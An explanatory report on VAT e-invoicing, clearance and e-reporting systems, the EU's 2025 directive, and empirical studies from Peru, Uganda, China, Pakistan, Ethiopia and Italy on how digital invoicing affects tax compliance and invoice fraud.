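More than 40 countries have introduced or plan to introduce e-invoicing for VAT, according to *When Enforcement Goes Digital* (Waseem, 2025). Not all require clearance, and many also use other methods to collect transaction data. These methods differ mainly in when the tax authority gets the data and whether it can stop an invoice.

| Arrangement | What the tax authority receives | When | Can it block an invoice? |
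|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance | Each invoice | Before the invoice is valid for tax | Yes |
| E-reporting | Details of each sale and purchase | After the invoice is issued, often with the VAT return | No |
| Fiscal device | Retail sales recorded by a certified till or printer | As the till records them | Usually not |
| Standard Audit File for Tax (SAF-T) | An extract from the firm's accounts in a common format | Periodically | No |
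| Exchange network, such as Peppol | Nothing, unless another rule requires a report | – | No |

The timing matters if the builder invents a purchase. Under e-reporting, the builder can still enter the false invoice in its return. The tax authority will find that the purchase has no matching sale, but perhaps only after paying a refund. Under clearance, the builder has no valid invoice to enter.

Clearance also gives both firms the same record. Under e-reporting, the seller and buyer often enter the details separately and make mistakes. Waseem cites a study of Uganda's system that compared what pairs of firms reported each month about their trade with each other. The seller's and buyer's figures differed in 79% of cases, often because of errors rather than evasion. A tax authority with that many mismatches will struggle to identify the ones caused by evasion.

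Fiscal devices are for shops and restaurants, where customers don't need an invoice to claim a credit. The till sends a sale to the tax authority only if the cashier rings it up. Waseem notes that some firms install "zappers", software that deletes or changes sales before the device transmits them.

Peppol is an international network of service providers that deliver structured invoices. The seller sends the invoice to its provider, which looks up the buyer's address and passes the file to the buyer's provider. Since January 2026, Belgium has required most invoices between domestic businesses to be electronic, with Peppol as the default route. The network can protect buyers from fake PDF invoices emailed by strangers if the providers check who their customers are. But invoices don't have to pass through a tax authority, so Peppol alone doesn't give tax inspectors invoice records to compare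 with VAT returns.

### What will EU law require?

From 1 July 2030, businesses in the EU will have to issue e-invoices for sales to businesses in other member states and report the data to their tax authority. The requirement comes from the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive (EU) 2025/516* (2025), part of the VAT in the Digital Age package. The directive took effect on 14 April 2025, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2025/516* (2025) gives 30 June 2030 as the deadline for member states to pass the national laws needed for these rules.

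The main target is cross-border missing-trader fraud. A business that buys from another member state pays its supplier no VAT. A fraudster can therefore import phones free of VAT, sell them at home with VAT added, and disappear with the tax. The directive puts the EU's VAT gap in 2020 at €93 billion and losses from this kind of fraud at €40–60 billion.

At present, sellers report these sales in periodic summaries. Under the new rules:

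- The seller must issue the e-invoice within ten days of the event that makes the tax due, and report the data when it does so.
- The buyer must report the purchase too, within five days according to Grant Thornton's *ViDA and digital reporting*. A member state can waive this if its other rules ensure that the seller's data arrive.
- The report must include bank details, so that tax authorities can follow the money as well as the goods.
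- The national authority must pass the data to a central EU system within a day, Lotito Fedele explains, and the system will store them for at least ten years.

If everyone meets the deadlines, the authority in the buyer's country can learn of an import within about eleven days. Fraudsters who trade for months before disappearing would then be visible much earlier, but those who disappear within a fortnight may still get away.

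The EU scheme is e-reporting, not clearance. According to Accountancy Europe's *VAT and the Digital Age* (2025), member states will not be able to require the tax authority to authorise these cross-border e-invoices in advance, but they may make a compliant e-invoice a condition for deducting VAT. This would give buyers the same reason as in Italy to insist on a proper invoice.

The directive leaves governments more choice over domestic sales. They don't have to introduce real-time reporting, but any new system must follow the EU model. Countries that already had such a system, including Italy, have until 2035 to bring its reporting into line. Governments used to need special permission from the EU to make domestic e-invoicing compulsory, and Italy's current permission runs to the end of 2027. The directive removed that requirement. The VAT Committee (2025), which advises on EU VAT rules,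 explains that this change applied as soon as the directive entered into force, so governments can require domestic e-invoices without waiting for 2030.

### Why does matching catch only one kind of evasion?

Once a tax authority has transaction data, its computers can match each sale against the corresponding purchase. Waseem divides VAT evasion into three kinds and argues that matching can automatically detect only one of them.

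In **unilateral evasion**, one party reports a transaction and the other does not. For example, the merchant leaves the steel sale out of its VAT return, but the builder claims the credit.

In **collusive evasion**, both parties agree to report the same false version of a sale. For example, the merchant and the builder might put 4,000 of a 10,000 sale on the invoice and settle the rest in cash.

The third kind covers **flying invoices and missing traders**. Flying invoices are for goods or services that nobody supplied, and ghost firms exist to issue them. A missing trader may make real sales, but it disappears without handing over the VAT.

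Matching compares the VAT that the seller declares with the credit that the buyer claims:

| What happens | VAT the seller declares | Credit the buyer claims | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sale of 10,000 | 2,200 | 2,200 | Yes |
| The merchant omits the sale | 0 | 2,200 | No |
| Both record only 4,000 | 880 | 880 | Yes |
| A ghost firm invoices for 10,000 of steel that does not exist | 2,200, which it never pays | 2,200 | Yes |

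Matching works against unilateral evasion because the parties have opposite interests. The builder wants to deduct any amount the merchant leaves out.

Collusion removes that conflict, but it brings no VAT gain on the steel alone. When they hide 6,000 of the price, the merchant avoids 1,320 in VAT and the builder loses 1,320 in credit. The two gain overall when the builder also hides part of its own sale. If the builder charges the household 15,000 before VAT but records only 6,000, it avoids 1,980 in VAT on the other 9,000. Its low recorded purchases make its low recorded sales look plausible, and the household files no VAT return that could contradict them.

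With a ghost firm, the two sets of figures agree, possibly because the same people arranged both. Comparing the VAT the firm declared with the VAT it paid would eventually reveal the debt. By then the firm may have no assets and no traceable owner, and the buyer will already have used the credit.

Waseem accepts that better data can help with the other two kinds of evasion, but an auditor still has to investigate. For example, a computer can flag a month-old company that suddenly invoices for millions, but someone must then check whether it has a warehouse, staff or any steel. Beijing and Shenzhen are testing e-invoicing platforms that use blockchain, a shared ledger that makes later changes evident. Waseem points out that even this cannot guarantee that the original entry described a real transaction.

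### Which versions of the steel fraud does clearance stop?

#### A forged PDF with no record in the system

The builder asks an AI model for an invoice from the merchant and gets a perfect copy, with the right logo and the next number in the merchant's series. Under clearance, the builder can't use this PDF to claim the 2,200, because the exchange system has no matching file and the PDF alone has no value for VAT. A better image generator wouldn't help, since the tax office doesn't need to look at the image.

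The builder could try to submit a false file in the merchant's name. In Italy, the formal checks might not stop it, but the tax agency would then expect 2,200 from the merchant, who would have good reason to object. In Poland, the builder would also have to get past the login.

Clearance also helps when a stranger sends the builder a forged PDF and asks for payment. An accounts clerk who knows that Italian suppliers must use the exchange system can refuse to pay an invoice that arrives only by email. This protection depends on the clerk routinely checking how invoices arrive, because the tax system doesn't control the builder's bank account. It is also weaker for invoices from foreign suppliers, which may legitimately arrive outside the system.

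#### A cleared invoice from a ghost firm

Here, the builder gets its invoice from a company that exists only on paper but has a genuine VAT number. The company sends a correctly completed file, the system accepts it and delivers it to the builder, and the builder claims the 2,200. Clearance doesn't stop this fraud because the invoice is authentic, even though its contents are false.

The tax office learns the names, date and amount on an invoice almost at once and can act if it recognises the issuer as suspicious. Agenzia delle Entrate (2026) reports that in 2025 it closed 12,000 VAT registrations of "open and close" firms, its term for firms that start up and soon shut down.

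A dishonest company can also send a valid e-invoice to a builder that never ordered anything, in the hope that someone will pay it. The system will deliver this invoice too, so the builder has to catch it by checking it against its own orders and delivery notes.

#### A sale that nobody invoices

The merchant sells 10,000 worth of steel for cash and issues no invoice. The exchange system can check only the files it receives, so it has nothing to reject.

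Clearance makes selling without an invoice less attractive when the customer is a business. Without an accepted invoice, the builder loses a 2,200 VAT credit and its proof of a 10,000 cost, so the merchant would have to offer a large discount. A household doesn't need an invoice for either purpose, so if the builder offers to do the 15,000 job in cash without VAT, the household can save up to 3,300 and the builder can hide the income.

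An auditor may still spot a gap between what a firm buys and what it sells. If suppliers have invoiced the merchant for far more steel than it has invoiced to customers, the rest should be in stock. But an Italian auditor with only the retained fiscal data will see amounts of money, not tonnes, so will need the full invoices or the firm's stock records.

#### A genuine invoice with new bank details

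In the last version, the steel is real, the merchant issues a correct invoice and the system accepts it. A criminal who has been reading the merchant's email then writes to tell the builder that the merchant has changed banks. The builder pays the 12,200 into the criminal's account. This is payment-diversion fraud, and clearance does not stop it. The tax is still correct, since the merchant owes its 2,200 and the builder is entitled to its credit.

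Clearance can help if the criminal has altered a copy of the invoice, because the builder can compare that copy with the file from the exchange system, which may include the merchant's bank details. But the fraud doesn't need a false invoice, since an email about a new account is enough. And if the criminal has taken over the merchant's invoicing software, as in the Australian case that ICAEW describes, the cleared invoice itself may contain the false account number.

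Some new rules will connect invoices with payments. From January 2027, Polish businesses that pay each other by bank transfer will have to quote the invoice's KSeF number, and from 2030 the EU will collect bank details. These measures should help tax officials trace money, but they don't require anyone to confirm, before the builder pays, that the account belongs to the merchant.

UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, which compiles data from banks and payment firms, puts British losses from invoice and mandate scams at £41.3 million in 2025, across 2,305 cases. In these scams, the victim means to pay a genuine supplier or tradesperson, but a criminal redirects the money, often after intercepting emails or breaking into an email account. Business accounts lost £28 million of the total, or about £23,000 per case. Victims recovered 48% of the money overall, but businesses recovered only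 38% of theirs.

These losses were the lowest on record and 40% below those of 2020, even though AI made invoices and emails much easier to fake over the same period. Clearance can't explain the fall, because Britain will not require e-invoices until 2029. UK Finance attributes the fall to the industry's spending on prevention and customer education. It doesn't report how many cases involved an altered invoice and how many involved only a message about a new account, so the share that clearance might have prevented is unknown.

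Payment diversion also causes much smaller losses than the tax frauds. It made up 7% of the £576.4 million that British victims lost in 2025 through payments they were tricked into authorising. That is about 60p per resident, while the EU's estimate for missing-trader fraud works out at roughly €90 to €130 per resident. The comparison is rough because the British figure includes only losses that banks recorded and the EU figure is an estimate for an earlier year.

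## Did firms report more tax after e-invoicing became compulsory?

In most of the countries studied, firms reported more tax after e-invoicing became compulsory. Estimates of the increase range from a few per cent to nearly 150%. If firms had been hiding sales or claiming credits on forged invoices, compulsory e-invoicing should make at least some of them report more VAT.

Some of that spread is because researchers measured different amounts. A firm's VAT liability is the tax on its sales in a period minus the credit on its purchases. Its VAT payment is the money it hands over, which can be much smaller if it has unused credits from earlier periods.

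### How did researchers isolate the effect in Peru?

Comparing Peru's tax revenue before and after the reform would be misleading, because the economy was slowing down as e-invoicing spread. VAT revenue fell from 8.8% of GDP in 2014 to 7.8% in 2017. *Digitalization to improve tax compliance* (Bellon, Dabla-Norris and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by using the reform's timetable, under which the tax authority brought firms into the system in groups. The first group, 238 of the country's largest issuers of invoices, had an original deadline of October 2014, while many small firms had until 2018.

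The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which here compares changes in firms whose e-invoicing deadline had arrived with changes in firms still waiting for theirs. Suppose that during a slowdown, reported sales rise by 3% in the first group and fall by 4% in the second. Because the slowdown affects both groups, the estimated effect of the reform is the difference, 7 percentage points. The method works only if the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the reform. The researchers allowed for each firm's own growth trend and generally found no significant difference between the groups in the six quarters before the deadline.

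The main sample contains about 53,000 firms, which paid 85% of Peru's domestic VAT. The table shows the average changes in the first year. "Small and medium" firms are those with annual sales below about $3 million.

| | All firms | Small and medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported sales | +7.4% | +10.6% | +3.8% |
| Reported purchases | +5.5% | +10.1% | +0.1%* |
| VAT liabilities | +8.2% | +11.6% | +4.3%* |
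| VAT payments | +5.4%* | +19.6% | −10.9% |

*Too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

The effects grew during the year. By the fourth quarter after the deadline, reported sales were 15% higher and reported purchases 11% higher.

These figures describe the effect of being told to adopt e-invoicing, and many firms were late. Only 40–60% had switched by the original deadlines, which the tax authority then extended by about a year on average. The order to switch raised adoption by about 45 percentage points in the first year, so the estimated effect on firms that really switched because of it is larger:

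7.4% / 0.448 = 16.6% more reported sales

This calculation assumes that the order had no effect on firms that ignored it. That is doubtful, since a firm that missed its deadline may have feared an audit and started reporting more anyway.

Reported sales probably rose mainly because firms reported a larger share of what they already sold, rather than because they sold more. Employment rose by only 1.6%, while reported sales per worker rose by 4.4%. The researchers could not fully rule out a gain in productivity, because e-invoices save firms time and paper.

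Reported sales rose most in construction (24.4%), which already had a reputation for poor compliance. Reported sales in hotels and restaurants did not change measurably.

### Why did total payments in Peru fall?

The average firm's payments rose by 5.4%, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no change. This average gives every firm equal weight, but large firms pay most of the tax. By Bellon and colleagues' rough calculation, total VAT liabilities across all the firms rose by 6.7% in the first year, but total payments fell by 3.1%.

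They attribute the fall to stored credits. A firm gets a credit when it pays more VAT on its purchases than it charges on its sales. In Peru only exporters can normally get such credits refunded in cash, so other firms keep them and set them against later bills. About a third of the firms had stored credits when the study period began. Suppose a builder owes 1,000 a quarter and has 5,000 in stored credits. If e-invoicing makes it declare another 116, it still pays nothing and uses up its credits a little faster.

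That example explains why payments might not rise. For payments to fall, firms must have used more credits than before or built up new ones. Some apparently built up new ones. Among small and medium firms with stored credits, reported purchases rose by 12.3%, while the rise in their reported sales was smaller and statistically uncertain. Tax returns don't show whether those extra purchases were real.

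The researchers expect collections to rise eventually, as firms use up their old credits. By the fourth quarter the average firm was already paying a statistically significant 13% more. Peru's tax authority made no important change to how it selected firms for checks during these years, so firms were responding mainly to the possibility that the authority would use the new data.

### Which firms did the Peruvian estimate leave out?

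The main estimate excludes the firms most relevant to forgery. Auditors had already caught the 7,443 firms in two of the groups required to adopt e-invoicing in "unreal operations", meaning fraudulent transactions. At most 20% of these firms adopted e-invoicing, compared with more than 80% in the other groups, and a large number closed after the authority announced the requirement.

Bellon and colleagues reasonably left these firms out because the authority was auditing and watching them more closely at the same time, so nobody could tell which measure had changed their behaviour. The results were similar when the researchers added the roughly 600 that still fitted their sample. But 600 firms among 53,000 could hardly have moved the average, and this check still excluded the firms that no longer fitted the sample.

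The main sample also includes only firms that reported sales in every quarter of the study. This means the same firms are compared throughout, but it excludes any ghost firm that opened, issued false invoices for a year and shut down. When the researchers included firms that opened or closed during the period, the estimated effects were larger. Part of that difference only reflects a change in the mix of firms, because small firms were more likely to close.

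In the wider group of firms, closures rose between the announcement of each deadline and the deadline itself. They rose most in sectors with poor compliance, including construction and services. Some owners may have closed because they expected the new system to expose them, and others because they could not afford the switch. If many of the closed firms had been issuing false invoices, the main estimate may exclude the reform's largest effect on fraud.

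### Did it work for very small firms?

Peru extended the e-invoicing requirement to its smallest businesses between 2019 and 2022. Ganiko and Santisteban (2025), in *Facturación electrónica en el Perú*, estimate that these businesses' VAT payments rose by 5–8% in the year after they joined. Both economists work for the secretariat of Peru's Fiscal Council, which monitors public finances, but wrote in their own names.

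This study also used the staggered timetable and followed firms that stayed active from 2016 to 2023. The effect was stronger among small firms, which already had some accounting capacity, and more gradual among micro firms.

The increase per firm is modest. Businesses in the largest size group paid about 17,000 soles of VAT a year, so an increase of 5–8% would be 850 to 1,360 soles. Those in the smallest group paid about 1,000 soles, for which the same increase would be 50 to 80 soles. The smallest group made up 73% of the firms but paid 11% of the VAT.

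Unlike Bellon and colleagues, Ganiko and Santisteban found some of the largest increases in accommodation and food services, along with transport. Small cafés may have hidden more of their sales than the larger restaurants in the earlier study. The pandemic may also have affected the result. The authority postponed the deadlines for micro firms because of the pandemic, to 2021 and 2022, when restaurants and hotels were recovering from closures. The deadlines depended on firm size, so if larger and smaller businesses recovered at different speeds, the difference could be mistaken for an effect of e-invoicing.

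### What happened when Uganda tightened enforcement?

In January 2021, Uganda introduced EFRIS, an e-invoicing system that required businesses to send their sales data to the revenue authority in real time. In April 2022, the authority ordered about 5,000 larger firms to connect their accounting systems directly to EFRIS, which gave those firms less opportunity to change the figures before sending them.

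Lees, Jouste and colleagues (2025) studied this second step in *The panopticon taxman*, so their estimate measures the effect of stricter enforcement of e-invoicing, not its introduction. The 5,000 firms were larger than most others, so an ordinary comparison group's figures might already have been following a different trend. The researchers therefore used synthetic difference-in-differences, which gives more weight to the unaffected firms whose earlier figures moved most like those of the affected firms.

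According to Lees and colleagues, the affected firms:

- reported 43% less in purchases;
- reported 39% less in sales;
- increased their reported VAT liabilities by nearly 150%.

VAT liabilities could more than double while reported sales fell because a VAT liability is a small difference between two large numbers. In an invented example, a firm reports sales of 1,000,000 and purchases of 980,000, so it owes VAT on 20,000. If its reported sales fall by 39% to 610,000 and its reported purchases fall by 43% to 558,600, it owes VAT on 51,400, which is 157% more.

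Many Ugandan firms had large credits from past years, and much of the 150% improvement came from these credits shrinking. So the figure also doesn't mean that the government collected two and a half times as much money. At the end of the study period, the average affected firm still had a negative liability, meaning that on paper the state owed it money.

Reported purchases fell, as one would expect if firms had been claiming credits on false invoices. Reported sales also fell, which is more troubling. In an article for the International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD), the researchers say they found no matching fall in employment or in the revenues on firms' income-tax returns, and conclude that the firms had not shrunk. The firms had apparently begun to hide sales from the VAT system because they could no longer exaggerate their purchases.

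The evidence would also fit if some firms had been issuing false invoices for others to use. Such a firm would report fewer sales once it stopped, and its income-tax return would not change if it had never declared the invented sales there. Both explanations may be partly right.

EFRIS also seems to have brought more firms into the VAT system. After its launch, about 12,000 firms filed VAT returns for the first time. Many had previously filed income-tax returns showing sales well above the threshold for compulsory VAT registration. But many of the new filers reported little or no activity, so revenue did not grow in proportion to the number of filers.

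### Did encrypted invoices reduce false claims in China?

China's 2001 reform came closest to testing verification at the source. Until then, most invoices were handwritten, and a buyer could add a digit or invent the whole document. To check an invoice, a tax official had to find the seller's copy, sometimes in another province.

Under the second phase of the Golden Tax Project, a computer issued the invoice, printed a unique encrypted code on it and sent the code, the firms' identities and the value of the sale to a central database. An official who looked up an invented invoice would find no matching code. The government linked its databases nationally in July 2001 and phased out handwritten invoices, starting with the largest transactions. By January 2003 every VAT invoice had to go through the system.

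The reform covered the whole country, which left no unaffected firms to use as a comparison group. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Adoption and Taxation*, therefore compared industries that had more reason to cheat with industries that had less. Chinese firms could deduct the VAT on materials but got no deduction for wages, rent or interest. Tax officials told the researchers that firms with few genuine deductions had the strongest incentive to invent some. By the researchers' measure, non-deductible costs were 24% of sales in sugar production and 60% in cigarette manufacturing.

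The researchers used data on manufacturers with annual revenues above 5 million yuan from 1998 to 2007. Their equation is, in simplified form:

VAT = *β* × (non-deductible share × after reform) + industry effect + year effect

"After reform" equals 1 from 2002 and 0 before. The industry effect removes lasting differences between industries, and the year effect removes changes common to all of them. *β* measures how much more VAT payments rose where the non-deductible share was higher. The estimated rise was 1,634,000 yuan per firm larger at a share of 100% than at a share of zero.

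No industry was at either extreme, so Fan and colleagues multiplied *β* by the gap between the average share and the lowest one:

1,634,000 × (0.397 − 0.244) = 250,000 yuan per firm

The estimated increase accounts for 13.7% of the growth in firms' average VAT payments between 1998 and 2007. It came from smaller deductions, not larger reported sales, which supports the idea that firms had been claiming for purchases they never made.

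The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The researchers say that deductions fell by 37% at a firm with the average non-deductible share, but they are comparing it with a hypothetical firm that has no non-deductible costs. Using the same gap as in the VAT calculation would give a fall of about 14%. The paper's 13.7% figure relies on an average VAT bill that rose from 3.6 to 5.4 million yuan, which is hard to reconcile with the regression results, where the average for the whole period is only 1.5 million.

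Two earlier versions of the research reported different figures. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Computerizing VAT Invoices in China*, attributed 27.1% of VAT revenues over the next five years to the reform. Qian, Liu and colleagues followed a fixed set of firms in *The Dynamic Effects of Computerized VAT Invoices on Chinese Manufacturing Firms* and attributed 10.8% of cumulative VAT revenues to the reform. These percentages have different denominators from the 13.7%, so the three figures are not estimates of the same quantity. Both earlier versions suggest that the gains shrank over time, perhaps as firms found other ways to evade tax.

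China's entry into the World Trade Organization in December 2001, just before the first year that counts as "after reform", also weakens the comparison between industries. If trade helped industries with high wage bills more than others, some of the growth attributed to the encrypted invoices could be due to trade. However, even the least affected industries had some reason to cheat and also came under the new system, so the researchers think they probably understated the effect.

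### What did fully electronic invoices add?

Twenty years later China replaced these invoices with fully electronic ones on a single national platform. The government tested the platform in some regions from 2021 and then extended it to the others. *Does electronic invoicing lead to stronger tax compliance?* (Tao and Li, 2026) used this gradual rollout to study companies listed on Chinese stock exchanges from 2019 to 2023.

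Tao and Li studied income tax rather than VAT. Their main measure is the effective tax rate, a company's income-tax expense divided by its pre-tax profit. This rate averaged 16.1% and rose by 0.91 percentage points after the reform. Reported revenues fell by 1.90% and reported costs by 2.08%. Tao and Li conclude that companies had been using inflated or fictitious invoices to exaggerate their costs, and that the reform limited this.

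The data give only weak support for that explanation. The difference between the two falls is 0.18 percentage points, while each estimate has a margin of error of more than 1.5 points. The effective tax rate is also an awkward measure of invented costs. Suppose a company reports a profit of 100 and pays 25 in tax. If it stops claiming a fake cost of 10, its profit rises to 110 and its tax to 27.5, but its effective rate is still 25%. The rate rises only if tax grows faster than accounting profit, for example because the company records a cost that it can no longer deduct.

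Tao and Li's estimate is higher for state-owned companies than for private ones, at 1.26 points compared with 0.78, although they report a stronger effect at private companies. The state-owned estimate is less precise because that group is smaller. The sample leaves out companies that made a loss, and the listed companies in it face stricter disclosure rules than most firms, so it provides little evidence about the small, short-lived firms that sell false invoices.

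### What did other kinds of digital reporting achieve?

One often-quoted figure comes from Pakistan, which introduced monthly e-reporting in 2008 under a system that did not clear invoices. Waseem, who co-wrote a study of the system, puts the resulting increase in VAT payments at nearly 30%.

Another Pakistani reform had a computer accept or reject each firm's claim for credit in real time, using a risk analysis that drew on more than the invoices. Shah (2026), in *Using computerized information to enforce VAT*, found that claims fell by 50%. About 10% of the firms under the new system were fakes set up for missing-trader fraud. Shah estimates that the country's net VAT collection rose by at least 10%.

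Ethiopia required shops and other firms to use electronic sales machines, a type of fiscal device. Mascagni, Mengistu and Woldeyes (2021), in *Can ICTs increase tax compliance?*, estimate that VAT revenue rose by 48% and income tax by at least 12%. In an earlier study of the same policy, *Information Technology and Fiscal Capacity in a Developing Country*, Ali, Shifa and colleagues (2015) estimate that VAT payments rose by about 22%.

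Results elsewhere were often poorer. Waseem reports that Kenya introduced such devices in 2005 but saw no lasting increase in VAT attributable to them, because many businesses avoided using them. An evaluation in Rwanda found an increase of 5.4%, which the country's revenue authority called "disappointing".

### Why do the estimates differ so much?

The headline figures measure different outcomes in different groups of firms:

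| Reform | Firms studied | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peru, e-invoicing | Small, medium and large firms | VAT liabilities | +8.2% |
| Peru, e-invoicing | Small and micro firms | VAT payments | +5–8% |
| Uganda, stricter e-invoicing | About 5,000 larger firms | VAT liabilities | Nearly +150% |
| China, encrypted invoices | Larger manufacturers | Growth in VAT payments | 13.7% of the growth |
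| China, fully electronic invoices | Listed companies | Effective income-tax rate | +0.91 points |
| Pakistan, e-reporting | VAT-paying firms | VAT payments | Nearly +30% |
| Ethiopia, sales machines | VAT-paying firms | VAT | +22% or +48% |

The size and even the direction of the effect can depend on which outcome is measured. In Peru, the same reform raised reported sales at the average firm by 7.4% and reduced total payments by 3.1% in the same year. Uganda's 150% figure is so high partly because its firms had been reporting purchases almost as large as their sales, or larger. The 43% fall in reported purchases gives a better idea of how much behaviour changed.

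The effect also depends on how much firms were hiding, because those that already report honestly have nothing to correct. Large Peruvian firms changed what they reported much less than small ones did. Ganiko and Santisteban list earlier estimates from other Latin American countries: Uruguay's VAT payments rose by 3.7% within six months, Mexico's collections by 2–7%, and Ecuador's by 17% in the first year of compulsory e-invoicing and 24% in the second. They think the differences reflect how many businesses were operating informally, what incentives governments offered and how capable each tax administration was.

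The extra tax collected also depends on how the tax authority uses the data, so one country can collect much less than another with the same software. Peru's authority had barely begun to use the data when the first study ended, whereas Pakistan's system could refuse a tax credit immediately. In Rwanda, most of the gain from e-invoicing came from making tax audits more effective, according to Kotsogiannis et al. (2025).

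Some of the variation also comes from the comparison groups. When a merchant moves to e-invoicing, the tax authority learns about the merchant's customers too, and those customers may start reporting honestly before their own deadline. The gap between the two groups then understates the reform's effect. It can also overstate the effect if firms inside the system take business from firms outside it.

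Peru's estimates are the most useful for a country considering clearance today, because they concern compulsory e-invoicing itself, cover firms of nearly every size and use a credible comparison group. They suggest that the average firm reports several per cent more VAT in the first year and that the effect is larger in small firms. The initial effect on tax actually paid is uncertain. The much higher figures from Uganda and Ethiopia come from stricter enforcement and from sales machines, in tax systems where firms may have been hiding more to begin with.

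### How much of the extra tax came from fewer forgeries?

A VAT return contains totals, so an increase can have several causes that look identical to the tax office. In the Italian version of the steel example, each of these changes raises the tax that firms report by 2,200:

- The builder stops claiming credit for a forged invoice.
- The builder stops claiming credit for an authentic invoice from a ghost firm.
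- The merchant declares a 10,000 sale that it used to hide.
- The builder corrects an honest mistake, having entered the same purchase twice.
- The builder really bought the steel, but from a small supplier that cannot yet issue e-invoices, so it loses a credit it deserved.

Only the first involves a forged document, and the last is a cost of the reform. Clearance can also stop a forgery without bringing in any more tax. If the builder replaces its forged invoice with a cleared one from a ghost firm, it still gets its 2,200.

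Uganda's mismatched returns show how common honest mistakes can be. *Strategic or Confused Firms?* (Almunia, Hjort and colleagues, 2020) estimates that 27% of firms there misreported in a way that increased their own tax bill. The other 73% misreported to their advantage, so most of the errors cost the state money. Still, better records should reduce the tax that some firms pay, and a net increase in revenue doesn't show those reductions.

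Reported purchases are a poor guide to forgery. In Peru, the tax authority had hoped e-invoicing would reduce fake purchase invoices, but reported purchases rose. Bellon and colleagues call this surprising and suggest that firms began to record real purchases they had previously kept off the books. A firm that stops reporting 10,000 in fake purchases and starts reporting 15,000 in real ones will show an increase of 5,000, even though its fraud has ended. In Uganda and China, where reported purchases or deductions fell, a drop in false invoices probably explains more of the change, but we can't tell from the totals whether those invoices were forged or came from ghost firms.

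Fan and colleagues cite official audit statistics from China, where the tax office identified 11,952 suspected fraudulent VAT invoices in January 2001 and 1,475 in December. The share fell from 0.22% to 0.02%. If those are shares of the invoices checked, officials checked more than five million in January and at least as many in December, so the drop was not due to fewer checks.

The following year, a senior tax official declared that evasion with fake invoices had been "effectively resolved". The statistics cannot support such a broad claim because they come from the agency that ran the reform, cover a single year and have no comparison group. A code lookup also would not have exposed invoices that ghost firms issued through the official system.

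## Did invoice fraud itself fall?

Missing-trader VAT fraud probably fell in Italy in 2019, the first year of compulsory clearance. Estimates of the fall, based on trade statistics, range from €0.6 billion to €3.4 billion. Fraudsters don't declare what they steal, so researchers have to look for traces in other data, and forged invoices leave very few.

### How do trade statistics reveal a missing trader?

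Firms that trade enough goods with other EU countries must report this trade to Intrastat, the EU's system of trade statistics. Each shipment should therefore appear twice, as an export in the seller's country and as an import in the buyer's.

Suppose a missing trader in Italy buys €100,000 worth of phones, free of VAT, from a German wholesaler, resells them and disappears with the VAT it collects. The wholesaler reports the export because it may not know about the fraud, or because correct paperwork helps it look innocent. The missing trader has little reason to report the import, because it doesn't intend to pay the tax. If honest Italian firms import another €400,000 worth of the same phones from Germany that month, Germany records exports of €500,000 and Italy records imports of €400,000.

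Heinemann and Stiller (2023), in *Digitalization and Cross-Border Tax Fraud*, use this mismatch as a measure of the fraud. For each product, exporting country and month, they calculate

trade data gap = ln(exports to Italy reported abroad / imports reported in Italy)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For the phones, the gap is ln(500,000 / 400,000) = 0.22. If everyone reported everything, it would be close to zero, or slightly below, because import values include freight and insurance and export values don't.

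Clearance applied only to sales inside Italy, but a missing trader makes its money on those sales. Its business customers need accepted invoices, so the tax agency can soon see how much VAT the trader owes. These invoices are authentic, because the trader issues them itself. If clearance reduced this fraud, it did so by making the fraud riskier rather than by stopping forgeries.

### How much did the gap shrink?

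The study covers trade between Italy and the 27 other countries then in the EU, from January 2018 to December 2019. It excludes fuel, for which e-invoicing had become compulsory six months early, and has about 1.3 million monthly observations.

Heinemann and Stiller used difference-in-differences, with goods under the reverse charge as the comparison group, because a simple before-and-after comparison could pick up any change in how Italy collects trade statistics. Buyers of reverse-charge goods pay the VAT straight to the state, so a missing trader has no VAT to steal.

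| Average trade data gap | 2018 | 2019 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goods | 0.262 | 0.068 | −0.194 |
| Reverse-charge goods | 0.027 | −0.033 | −0.060 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −0.134 |

A gap of 0.262 means reported exports were about 30% higher than reported imports. By 2019 they were only 7% higher, close to the level for reverse-charge goods.

These averages cover a slightly different mix of products each year. The main estimate compares the same product from the same country over time. In simplified form, the equation is:

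trade data gap = *δ* × (ordinary goods × after reform) + product-and-country effect + month effect

The estimate of *δ* is −0.073, about half the raw difference in the table, meaning the ratio of exports to imports fell by 7% more for ordinary goods than for reverse-charge goods. The 95% margin of error runs from less than 1% to about 13%, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

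To convert this into lost tax, the researchers multiplied the exports by the estimated excess and by the VAT rate:

lost VAT = exports in 2018 × (1 − *e*^*δ*) × VAT rate

In the final version of the study, they gave heavily traded products more weight, which changed *δ* to −0.056 when weighted by exports and −0.048 when weighted by imports. At −0.056, every €1 billion of exports taxed at 22% would have hidden about €12 million of stolen VAT. For all goods together, they estimate that e-invoicing reduced cross-border VAT fraud by €2.2–2.6 billion from 2018 to 2019, about 7% of all the VAT that Italy failed to collect in 2018.

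### How reliable is that figure?

The working paper and the final version use the same trade data but reach very different totals:

| How the researchers calculated the effect | Reduction in fraud |
|---|---|
| Separately for each exporting country (working paper) | €0.6–1.0 billion |
| One average for all countries (working paper) | €3.2–3.4 billion |
| One average, weighted by trade (final version) | €2.2–2.6 billion |

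The lowest estimate includes only countries with a statistically detectable change. The gap shrank for goods from Hungary, Slovakia and Greece, and grew for goods from Estonia. For the other 23 countries, including Germany and France, the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from no change. In the working paper, Heinemann and Stiller considered the country-by-country figure the most accurate.

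The Italian finance ministry estimated that e-invoicing brought in €1.7–2.1 billion of extra VAT in 2019. It compared actual revenue with the revenue expected from the state of the economy, so its figure should include every kind of evasion that clearance reduced. The study's final estimate for cross-border fraud alone is higher than that. The two figures refer to different years, but they are unlikely to both be precise.

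The trade data gap is also noisy. It often differs from its average by a factor of more than six in either direction, far more than fraud could plausibly explain. It misses some fraud entirely. The researchers had to drop months in which either country recorded no trade in a product, because the logarithm of zero is undefined, so the data exclude any case where a missing trader was the product's only importer that month.

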